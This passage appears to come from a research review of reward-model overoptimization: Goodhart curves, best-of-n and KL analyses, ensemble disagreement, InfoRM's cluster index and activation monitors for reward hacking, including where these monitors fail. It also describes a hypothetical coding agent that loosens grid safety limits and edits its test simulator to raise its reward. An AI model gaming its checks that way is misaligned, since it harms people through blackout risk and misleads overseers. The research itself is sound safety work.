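| 2 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The heavy-tailed curve rises along with the normal one up to a threshold of about 3, then falls back toward zero. Kwa and colleagues proved that this happens for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. An answer that passes a very high threshold nearly always does so because of one enormous error that is unrelated to its quality. A developer who measured only the first three thresholds would see improvement with diminishing returns and could reasonably expect a plateau.

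When only mediocre answers have errors, the gold reward peaks early, falls by more than half and then partly recovers. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to zero at extreme thresholds, but the limit is 1. Among the answers with errors, those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass, so they make up nearly all of the selection as the threshold rises. The mistake does not affect their main point that an unbiased, light-tailed error can still cap the gold reward when the error depends on quality. The example is discouraging for forecasting because neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas allows a curve to fall and then recover, as this one and the one for the riddle about holes do.

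### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall for tasks with a finite number of states and actions, without assuming anything about the distribution of errors. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. This makes each policy a point in space and each reward function a direction. The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces.

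Optimizing the proxy moves the policy through this shape in the direction of steepest proxy increase. If the angle between the proxy and gold directions is below 90 degrees, the gold reward rises at a constant rate until the policy reaches a face. The policy then has to turn and follow the face, which may lower the gold reward. For example, suppose the angle is 40 degrees and the face turns the path by 60 degrees. Before the turn, the gold reward rises by cos 40° = 0.77 per unit of distance. If the path turns away from the gold direction, the angle grows to 100 degrees and the rate becomes cos 100° = −0.17. If the path turns toward the gold direction, the rate becomes cos 20° = 0.94. Measurements taken before the turn cannot distinguish these outcomes.

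The proxy reward does give a signal, because its rate of increase drops at every turn (here from 1 to cos 60° = 0.5). Karwowski and colleagues proved that the gold reward is safe from falling as long as the proxy gain per unit of distance stays at or above

sin(θ) · (size of the proxy reward)

where θ is an upper limit on the angle between proxy and gold. Their early-stopping rule ends training at the first step below this level. In the example, sin 40° is 0.64 and the new rate is 0.5, so the rule stops the run at the face. Their printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem instead.

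They tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Across 30,400 combinations of settings and proxy, the gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it protects against every gold reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have risen after the turn.

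The rule can serve as a label-free warning only once the developer has a value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. An estimate that is too high stops the run earlier than necessary, while one that is too low may let the gold reward fall as far as it would without the rule. The developer also needs occupancy measures, which are hard to obtain for language models because every possible partial text is a separate state. Sampling can approximate these measures, but it adds noise and computation. The geometry shows why a proxy that looks good early can fail abruptly, but it does not yet give a usable stopping time for a language model.

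### The shapes a best-of-n curve can take

For best-of-n, the whole curve depends on how the gold reward varies with an answer's proxy percentile u. If the average gold reward at percentile u is r(u), then the gold reward at n is the average of r(u) with weights n·u^(n−1). Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by setting the derivative with respect to n to zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

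The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n slightly moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At n = 100, that percentile is the 99th. At the peak, the gold reward gained from this shift equals the gold reward lost.

Take r(u) = u − u^100 as an invented example. The gold reward follows the proxy ranking closely and turns down only in the top 4.5% of answers. The gold reward under best-of-n is then

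n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

It rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.82 at n = 10, then falls to 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.09 at n = 1,000. With a flaw in the top few percent of the ranking, 100 draws are no better than one.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call reward grokking), and immediate decline. They argue the slope of r at the bottom and top of the ranking determines which one occurs. For example, they predict steady improvement if the gold reward rises with the proxy at both ends.

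That prediction relies on their single-turn theorem, which does not hold in general. Suppose the gold reward r is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n scores 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Smoothing the steps in r would not change this. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds when r has only one peak, which may be common, but a developer would need gold scores across the whole ranking to check.

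Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune solves the peak equation numerically. They describe it as a one-time calibration that can use gold scores from a language model judge or a larger reward model. The method can't detect problems that are missing from its sample. In the example with r(u) = u − u^100, only about 45 of 1,000 labeled answers would come from the region where the gold reward falls, and an exploit that affects one answer in 10,000 would probably not appear.

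One experiment tuned soft best-of-n sampling, which picks among n answers at random but favors high scores. It used 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and a proxy reward that was deliberately reversed for the top-scoring answers. With the top 5% reversed, tuning raised the gold reward by about 10% over plain best-of-n when n was about 50 or more. A second experiment used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Tuning found a good stopping point for the proxies that led to overoptimization, but for those that conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimize.

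One of their results could reduce the compute needed to make forecasts for reinforcement learning. If the number of draws is one plus a Poisson variable, the selected answers match the best possible policy under a KL penalty to within 0.007 nats. A developer could use this to preview the best possible policy at many penalty strengths without training any of them. But PPO does not reach the best possible policy, so the preview would not give PPO's KL values.

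### Strong optimization and rare exploits

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a highly capable agent maximizes a fixed proxy without restraint. They set the threshold for catastrophe between two baselines. The higher one is the value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the goal, such as a randomly initialized network. The lower one is the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward with full knowledge of the environment. In their model, catastrophe therefore results from competence. A robot with a random controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function.

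They illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator, so its reward rises along with the risk of a serious blackout. The designers could fix this flaw once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

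The theorems cover only weak and unlimited optimization, and do not show how the gold reward changes between the early gain and the later catastrophe.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests that the change can be sudden. Suppose that the starting model produces some exploit with probability p, and that the exploit's proxy reward is higher than that of ordinary answers by Δ. Under a penalty of strength λ, the odds of the exploit against an ordinary answer are about

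p · e^(Δ/λ)

The exploit and ordinary answers become equally likely at a switching point where Δ/λ reaches log(1/p), which is 27.6 for p = 10⁻¹². The exploit's share rises from 1% to 99% as Δ/λ goes from 23.0 to 32.2, or from 83% to 117% of the optimization pressure at the switching point. The change is sharper for rarer exploits. For one as improbable as the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, with a log-probability of −1,340, the same rise from 1% to 99% takes place within about 0.3% of the switching point.

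The gold reward could improve smoothly through almost all of this, and its early values would not indicate the collapse. KL divergence would not give a warning either, because the exploit's contribution to it would rise from near zero to log(1/p) only during the switch. Actual training is less predictable than the formula, since PPO can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, and the first sample depends partly on chance. To forecast the switch, a developer would need to know p and Δ, which means finding the exploit before it appears in training.

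## Whether disagreement among reward models gives a warning

Ensemble disagreement might show that a policy has started to exploit its reward model before anyone has identified the exploit. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and scores every answer with all of them. The comparisons largely determine how the models score familiar answers, but scores for unfamiliar answers depend more on random differences in training. If the models increasingly disagree about the policy's answers, the policy may have moved beyond what they learned. The developer could measure this disagreement without new labels.

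Disagreement among reward models can warn of overoptimization only if the models make different mistakes, and the warning comes early enough only if their disagreement grows before the gold reward peaks. Researchers have studied the mistakes much more than the timing.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Most work on ensembles uses the spread to change the reward rather than to raise an alarm. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k of k reward models into one:

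mean score: M = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst-case score: the smallest of R₁, …, R_k

variance-penalized score: M − λ · [(R₁ − M)² + … + (R_k − M)²] / k

The constant λ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose that an answer is worth 0, and that some of five reward models overrate it by 5 points while the others score it correctly. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are:

| Models that overrate the answer | Variance | Mean score | Worst-case score | Variance-penalized score |
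|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst-case score is correct as long as one model is. The variance penalty works well when one model is wrong, but it leaves a positive reward when four are. Because the variance grows with the square of the error, the penalty barely corrects small errors. If a single model overrates the answer by 1 point, the penalized score is still 0.12, and it falls below zero only when the error exceeds 2.5 points. When all five models make the same mistake, the variance is zero and no combination helps. The variance is also the same whether one model is wrong or four are, so it does not show how far the mean is from the truth.

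### A remedy that works partly

Coste and colleagues tested the three scores by repeating the 2022 experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxy reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. An ensemble usually contained five proxies trained on identical data, which differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

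The experiments ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, which took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU for 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, optimizing the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalized score did not make the gold reward fall, with or without label noise. Optimizing the mean score made it fall when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold rewards were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

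The penalties were less effective in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which greatly reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

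These results show that disagreement carries some information about error, since penalizing it would otherwise not help. But the penalty changes which answers the policy learns to give, so the experiment does not show what a developer would have seen by monitoring disagreement during a run without the penalty.

The researchers also tracked the variance of the 44-million-parameter ensemble's scores during PPO, which comes closer to a warning signal. Under the mean score, which does not penalize disagreement, the variance rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the variance-penalized score with noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. The researchers do not compare when the variance grew with when the gold reward peaked, so it remains unclear whether the growth would have given any advance warning.

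A simple variance threshold can mislead. The variance started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so a value that signals trouble for one ensemble may be the starting value for another. Penalizing disagreement also makes it a much weaker signal, because the policy learns to avoid it. Without a KL penalty, the variance-penalized runs still overoptimized to some extent. If the variance measurements come from comparable runs, a developer would have seen the variance rise by about 20% while the gold reward was falling.

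### Agreement falls as training proceeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* to study how reward models diverge. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

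The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so accuracy would have given a developer little reason to prefer one to another. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit comparisons and 69.2% on the assistant comparisons. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 percentage points for every task and size.

The reward models' scores diverged under optimization. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of n summaries, then scored its picks with the other models. The table gives average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models on the Reddit task. The last column compares two measures of the gain over n = 1, one from the models with a different pretraining seed and one from the model used to pick the summaries.

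| n | Model that chose the summary | Models with the same pretraining seed | Models with a different pretraining seed | Share of the gain confirmed by different-seed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 76% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 76% |

A widening gap between the first and third score columns is compatible with a healthy run. The gap doubles from 0.27 at n = 4 to 0.53 at n = 64, but the share of the gain that the other models confirm stays the same, as expected when errors are normal and independent, in which case the gold reward never turns down. The chosen summaries were also much better than the starting model's. A larger reward model, which served as the gold standard, preferred the best-of-64 summaries 85% of the time. A falling share might be a better sign of trouble. With the 220-million-parameter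 models, the share slipped from 83% at n = 2 to 80% at n = 64. But best-of-64 reaches only 3.2 nats, and nobody has checked whether the share drops sharply near a peak.

During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training proceeded, most of all under weak KL penalties. It was substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one. The fall in agreement is what we would expect if disagreement warns of overoptimization. The difference between seeds also explains why Coste and colleagues' ensembles, whose members shared a pretrained model, may have understated how uncertain those members were.

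The gold standard shows which of these runs went wrong. The next table gives the larger model's average score for each final policy on the Reddit task. Each ensemble has five members with different pretraining seeds and uses their mean score.

| KL penalty | Single model, 220M | Ensemble, 220M | Single model, 3B | Ensemble, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
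| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With small reward models, the gold score peaked and then collapsed as the penalty weakened. The ensemble reduced the collapse but didn't prevent it. With large reward models, the gold score was still rising at the weakest penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues report that agreement fell during training, but they don't test whether it fell earlier or further in the runs that ended with low gold scores. If agreement also fell in the runs that ended well, a developer who stopped at the first sign of disagreement would have missed most of the gain available from the large models.

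In an earlier experiment, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, optimized a policy against one and used the other to measure the result. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The method takes little compute, and a fall in the second model's score would be direct evidence against continuing. But each model learns from only half the data. Both also started from language models with the same pretraining data, which Eisenstein and colleagues think hid some of the reward hacking.

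The choice of judge mattered in their own experiments too. Their larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged. When they replaced it with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, they found more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. A judge seems to be more useful the less it has in common with the reward models.

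### How well the spread tracks error

An alarm also depends on how well the spread among the models' scores measures error. Gleave and Irving tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), before most of the work on overoptimization. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model on comparisons of the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Each member got a new random output layer and a random half of the comparisons.

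The first test used the spread to choose which comparisons to label. If the spread measures uncertainty due to limited training data, labeling the comparisons with the largest spread should improve the reward model faster than labeling random ones. With a 417-million-parameter model and 4,096 labels, neither picking the comparisons with the highest variance nor having a randomly chosen ensemble member pick them did significantly better than random selection.

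To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full data set, treated its scores as the truth, and used them to label the data for new ensembles. They then compared each ensemble's spread on an answer pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in any of their experiments. Even at 0.36, the spread explained only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar, and Eisenstein and colleagues' later experiments with different pretraining seeds supported this. They also extrapolated that ensembles of thousands of members, far more than anyone uses, might be good enough.

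This is a serious negative result, but it concerns single comparisons between summaries that existing models had written. An alarm would average disagreement over thousands of answers, which would remove much of the noise in individual answers. The policy's later answers may also be stranger than anything in the test sets, and disagreement could be more informative on those answers. Still, the result suggests that a developer who uses disagreement to choose which of the policy's answers to send to human raters may learn no more than from a random sample.

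Some of the spread comes from differences in the models' zero points rather than from error. Training fixes only the differences between a model's scores, so the zero point can vary between models and between prompts. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured this effect in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, scored the answer pairs in a public benchmark on a scale from 1 to 20, and computed the variance across the ten models. The table shows the average variance for the better answer's score and for the difference between the two answers' scores.

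| Type of prompt | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale for models that differ only by chance. If a model's errors on two answers were unrelated, the variance of the difference between their scores would be about twice the variance of one score. The measured variance of the difference was smaller everywhere, and on reasoning prompts it was about a fiftieth of the single-score variance. Most of the raw spread therefore came from an offset that each model added to both scores, which cannot affect the choice between the answers.

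Before tracking the spread among reward models, a developer should remove the part of each model's score that depends only on the prompt. One way is to subtract the model's average score for the starting policy's answers to that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Without such a correction, the minimum and median of several models' scores mean little, and the spread may change only because the mix of prompts changed. Rank agreement among the models avoids the problem, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt does not change how it ranks the answers.

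### Errors that every member shares

The larger difficulty is that all members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the outputs of policies trained against their most diverse ensembles and found five changes that every member rewarded:

- In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them.
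- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. Labelers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing near that length.
- The same summaries copied much more from the post. The longest passage in common doubled in length.
- Summaries of news articles became shorter, because a short summary has fewer chances to contradict its article.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, for what is probably the same reason.

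The researchers explain this by where ensemble members disagree. Members tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training can change the decision. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate the same trend. If labelers slightly preferred longer summaries, every member learns that longer is better and gives very long summaries very high scores. This is a case of extremal Goodhart that disagreement doesn't reveal, because the members all make the same error.

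Bias shared by human labelers probably also explains part of why Coste and colleagues' results were more optimistic. Their proxies learned from labels generated by the gold model, with random noise added. Random label flips do not lead all the ensemble members to the same wrong preference, whereas a habit shared by human labelers does.

An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose that each of five reward models scores an answer as its true reward, plus an error that all five share, plus a private error with a standard deviation of 0.3. As optimization proceeds, the policy finds answers with a larger shared error:

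| Stage of training | Gold reward | Shared error | Average ensemble score | Standard deviation of private errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Early | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Late | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The gold reward peaks and then loses two thirds of its gain, while the disagreement stays at 0.3 throughout. The penalties do not help either. The smallest of the five scores averages 0.35 below their mean at every stage, so the worst-case score still rises from −0.35 to 1.95. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 always subtracts 0.04.

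No statistic computed only from the members' scores can recover the error they share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. In the last row of the example, the five scores average 2.3, but they would be the same if the true reward were 2.3 and the shared error zero. To tell these two cases apart, a developer needs an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

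For k members whose private errors have variance v, the two quantities separate cleanly:

variance of the ensemble mean's error = variance of the shared error + v/k

expected disagreement = v · (k − 1)/k

where disagreement is the variance that appears in the penalized score. The shared error appears only in the first line. More members reduce the private part of the mean's error and leave the shared part as it was. If the members' errors have a correlation ρ, then k models are worth only

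k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and no number of models is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for a panel of four reward models from three model families. They also cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading language models from seven families, acting as judges, amounted to about two independent votes. Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

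The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic. The researchers measured errors by subtracting the score of a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. Any error in that stand-in shifts all four measured errors by the same amount, so it looks like shared error. They prove that two stand-ins with unrelated errors would fix this, but such a pair is hard to find. The two they compared, from different model families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a guaranteed limit on how much an ensemble can overstate quality, but with the 80 pairs of answers they had, it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would take around 100,000 pairs.

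Much of the theory that supports variance penalties leaves out errors that the reward models share. Banerjee and colleagues model a reward model's scores as the true rewards plus normal noise that averages zero. In their simulated example with three possible answers, a policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of ending up worse than choosing at random. Taking each score's variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. However, the simulation supplied the correct variances and included no shared error. A developer has to estimate the variances from an ensemble, whose disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between its members.

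### Cheaper estimates from one reward model

Training and running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as one, and pretraining each from a different seed takes far more. *RewardUQ* (2026) reviews methods that need less compute, most of which put several small parts on top of one pretrained model. In one common design, the pretrained model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and several small networks each turn that list into a reward. The average of these rewards is the reward estimate r, and their standard deviation u measures uncertainty. For a constant β, the interval from r − βu to r + βu gives a range of plausible rewards, and the model counts as confident about a comparison when the two answers' ranges don't overlap.

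Other methods train several small sets of additional weights inside the model, or score each answer several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It treats some of the weights as uncertain, often those of the final layer, and estimates how much the score would vary with them. Other reward models predict their own variance, but that variance mainly reflects how much people disagree about an answer, rather than gaps in what the model has learned.

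*RewardUQ* compares common methods of estimating reward-model uncertainty by accuracy and by calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of preferences. Model size and the choice of pretrained starting point mattered most, and *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have done better with different design choices. Good calibration on a fixed set of comparisons is helpful, but it does not show that the uncertainty estimate will respond when a policy starts to exploit the reward model.

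Disagreement estimates that take little compute may not rise in time to give a warning. Small networks on top of one frozen model all receive the same list of numbers, so if that model represents a padded answer and an informative one the same way, each network gives both answers the same score. In the terms of the example, this design moves error from the private part to the shared part, which does not affect the spread. Eisenstein and colleagues raise a similar concern about dropout and recommend methods that explicitly represent an answer's distance from the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the policy's hidden states look different on overoptimized answers, so the policy itself is another source of information.

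Some remedies that take less compute than an ensemble leave no disagreement to measure. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with eight interchangeable components in some of its layers, then merged them into one ordinary model. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, two of their three versions generally reached higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using the mean, worst-case or variance-penalized score. The gold scores still declined after their peaks, and a developer could not use disagreement to detect this because the merged model gives only one score.

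### Disagreement as an alarm

The most serious risk is that low disagreement falsely reassures developers. The ensemble members would have disagreed little about the list-writing and padding that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because they all treated these as improvements. Simple counts would have caught both. If the share of answers written as lists rises from 8% to 50%, a reader should find about ten in a random sample of 20, instead of one or two. But the researchers chose what to count after seeing the outputs, whereas a developer would have to guess in advance.

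Disagreement gives a false alarm when it comes from private errors that averaging removes. Suppose that the shared error in the earlier example stays at zero while the standard deviation of the private errors rises from 0.3 to 1.0. The variance among the models' scores grows about elevenfold, but the error of the five-model average has a variance of only 0.2. If the answers' true rewards have a variance of 1 and all the variables are normally distributed, 83% of each gain in the average score is still a gain in true reward, compared with 98% before. The gold reward would keep rising, and a developer who stopped would miss that gain. Disagreement is a more relevant warning when a developer optimizes against one reward model and uses the others only as monitors, because that model's private errors are then not averaged out of the reward.

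Nobody appears to have measured the lead time, meaning how long before the gold reward peaks disagreement starts to rise. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether disagreement predicts that peak. Afrin and Shihab's study comes closest, but its experiments choose among at most 32 answers and measure the quality of the chosen one, not the point at which gold reward peaks. Coste and colleagues plotted variance and gold reward for similar PPO runs but did not compare when the two changed. Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement ten times in 20,000 steps, too rarely to detect a lead shorter than a tenth of the run.

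A proper test would record disagreement and gold reward at every checkpoint of many runs, choose an alarm threshold on some of them, and apply it unchanged to the rest. It would then measure how often the alarm came before gold reward peaked, and by how many steps. The test would need healthy runs as well as failures, because a signal that rises steadily in every run does no better than KL divergence. Even if 20 healthy runs produced no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Training the reward models would take relatively little compute, since Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models.

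## Warning signs measured inside the models during training

When reward models share a mistake, they agree with each other, so the mistake doesn't show up in the spread of their scores. The networks' internal representations of an answer contain more information than the final scores, and several research groups have searched them for signs of overoptimization. One group also asked the policy directly about exploits.

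A signal measured inside a model during training can detect bad answers that the policy already gives, or it can warn of them by changing while the policy still behaves well. Detecting the first bad answers can also serve as a warning for the whole run if average gold reward is still rising when they appear. To tell whether a signal detects or warns, researchers have to compare when it changes with when gold reward peaks or hacking begins, and few have done so.

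### Outliers in a compressed reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that has to compress each answer before scoring it. Its encoder reads a prompt and answer and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a small number of coordinates (128 worked best). Training draws a random point from these normal distributions, and a small network turns the point into a reward. The loss for a pair of answers is

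−log P(preferred answer wins) + β · (KL of preferred answer + KL of rejected answer)

The Bradley-Terry formula gives P. Each KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that answer is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the weight of that term in the loss. An encoder that ignored the answer could keep the KL terms at zero. Shifting the mean of one coordinate from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 nats, so training favors keeping a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to offset the weighted penalty. This design is called an information bottleneck.

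InfoRM's bottleneck removes details that don't help to predict the labels. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model. But the bottleneck keeps any detail that does predict the labels, including details that reflect a habit labelers share, so it does not solve the problem that the ensembles also failed to solve.

The warning signal comes from the compressed points. Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimized answers tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in this space, and they turned the observation into a number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

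1. Run the policy's current answers through the encoder and group the points into clusters.
2. Find the center of each cluster and measure its distance to the nearest answer from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 1,000 answers form one cluster whose center is 0.1 from the nearest starting answer, giving a CSI of 100. If 50 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, the CSI rises to 95 + 400 = 495, so moving 5% of the answers raises it almost fivefold.

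Miao and colleagues computed the CSI while training a 7-billion-parameter chat model on human preference data. With an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and then stayed high. With InfoRM it stayed much lower. GPT-4 judged which answers were overoptimized, following written guidelines that covered excessive caution, missing the user's intent, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the answers it flagged were among the outliers.

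The researchers call this detection timely, but they had no gold reward in these runs, so it is unknown when the CSI signal appears relative to the peak in gold reward. In separate simulated runs with a gold model, gold reward fell late in training when the policy was optimized against the ordinary reward model and kept rising with InfoRM. However, the CSI curves they compare with the outliers come from other runs. They also acknowledge that the signal has some latency and requires running the policy on test prompts. This evidence supports using the CSI to detect overoptimization but not to forecast it.

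The result held across sixteen data sets, but these only supplied prompts for generating answers, so the sixteen curves probably don't represent sixteen independent training runs. The method also needs InfoRM's compressed space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's space were not reliably overoptimized. A developer can still train against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as the researchers did.

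The CSI can miss overoptimization because it measures the distance to the nearest answer from the starting model and ignores how common that answer was. If a policy comes to write far more lists, as in the ensemble experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the new lists may still lie close to some starting answer and add almost nothing to the CSI. A good kind of answer that the starting model never gave would raise the CSI, which could cause a false alarm.

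A later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), replaces the clusters with a significance test. It measures each answer's distance from the average starting answer, scaled by how much the starting answers vary in each direction. It then reports the share of answers that would be improbably distant under the starting distribution, for example with a probability below 1%. This share is easier to interpret than the CSI, because an unchanged policy should score about 1% if the starting points are normally distributed. With 1,000 answers, a rise to 2% would be about three standard deviations above that. Such a rise would show that the policy had changed, but not whether the change was harmful, since every successful run changes the policy.

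### The policy's hidden states

The policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, also differ between normal answers and answers that exploit the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, published in January 2026, used 100 test prompts and, for each, eight exploiting and eight normal answers from the policy, selected by hand. The researchers passed the answers through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the last layer's hidden states over each answer. They compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting answers, 0.75 between two normal ones and 0.45 between one of each.

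This is detection rather than forecasting, because people had already identified the bad answers. The difference may also reflect little more than the answers' wording. In the researchers' example of a failed run, the reward model overrated apologies and the policy learned to apologize constantly. Any representation of text would separate apologies from ordinary answers. Running the same answers through a model that had not been through the training would show whether the policy's hidden states add any information beyond the wording.

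Hidden states also shift during training. The same answer produced clearly different states at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240, so a classifier fitted at one checkpoint may not work at a later one.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses activations to detect reward hacking while the policy is still writing. It reports that activations often reveal hacking even when the visible text looks harmless or ambiguous. A judge needs the complete answer, and the paper recommends using both activation monitoring and a judge. The monitor can detect hacking early in an answer, but not necessarily early in a training run, because the policy must already be hacking for the monitor to find anything.

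Such a detector could still warn about the run if it detected hacking while hacks were rare. Suppose it catches every hack but also flags 5% of honest answers. If 1% of answers are hacks, the flagged share rises only from 5% to 5.95%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for human ratings, detecting that rise reliably takes about 9,000 answers per checkpoint. An automatic monitor could judge that many answers at every checkpoint, though human raters could not.

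### Asking the policy about exploits

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (June 2026) looked for a signal that appears before reward hacking. Their idea, abbreviated PRIME, is that a policy first learns how its evaluator works and only later exploits it. They tested this on programming tasks, where the reward came from automated tests instead of a learned reward model.

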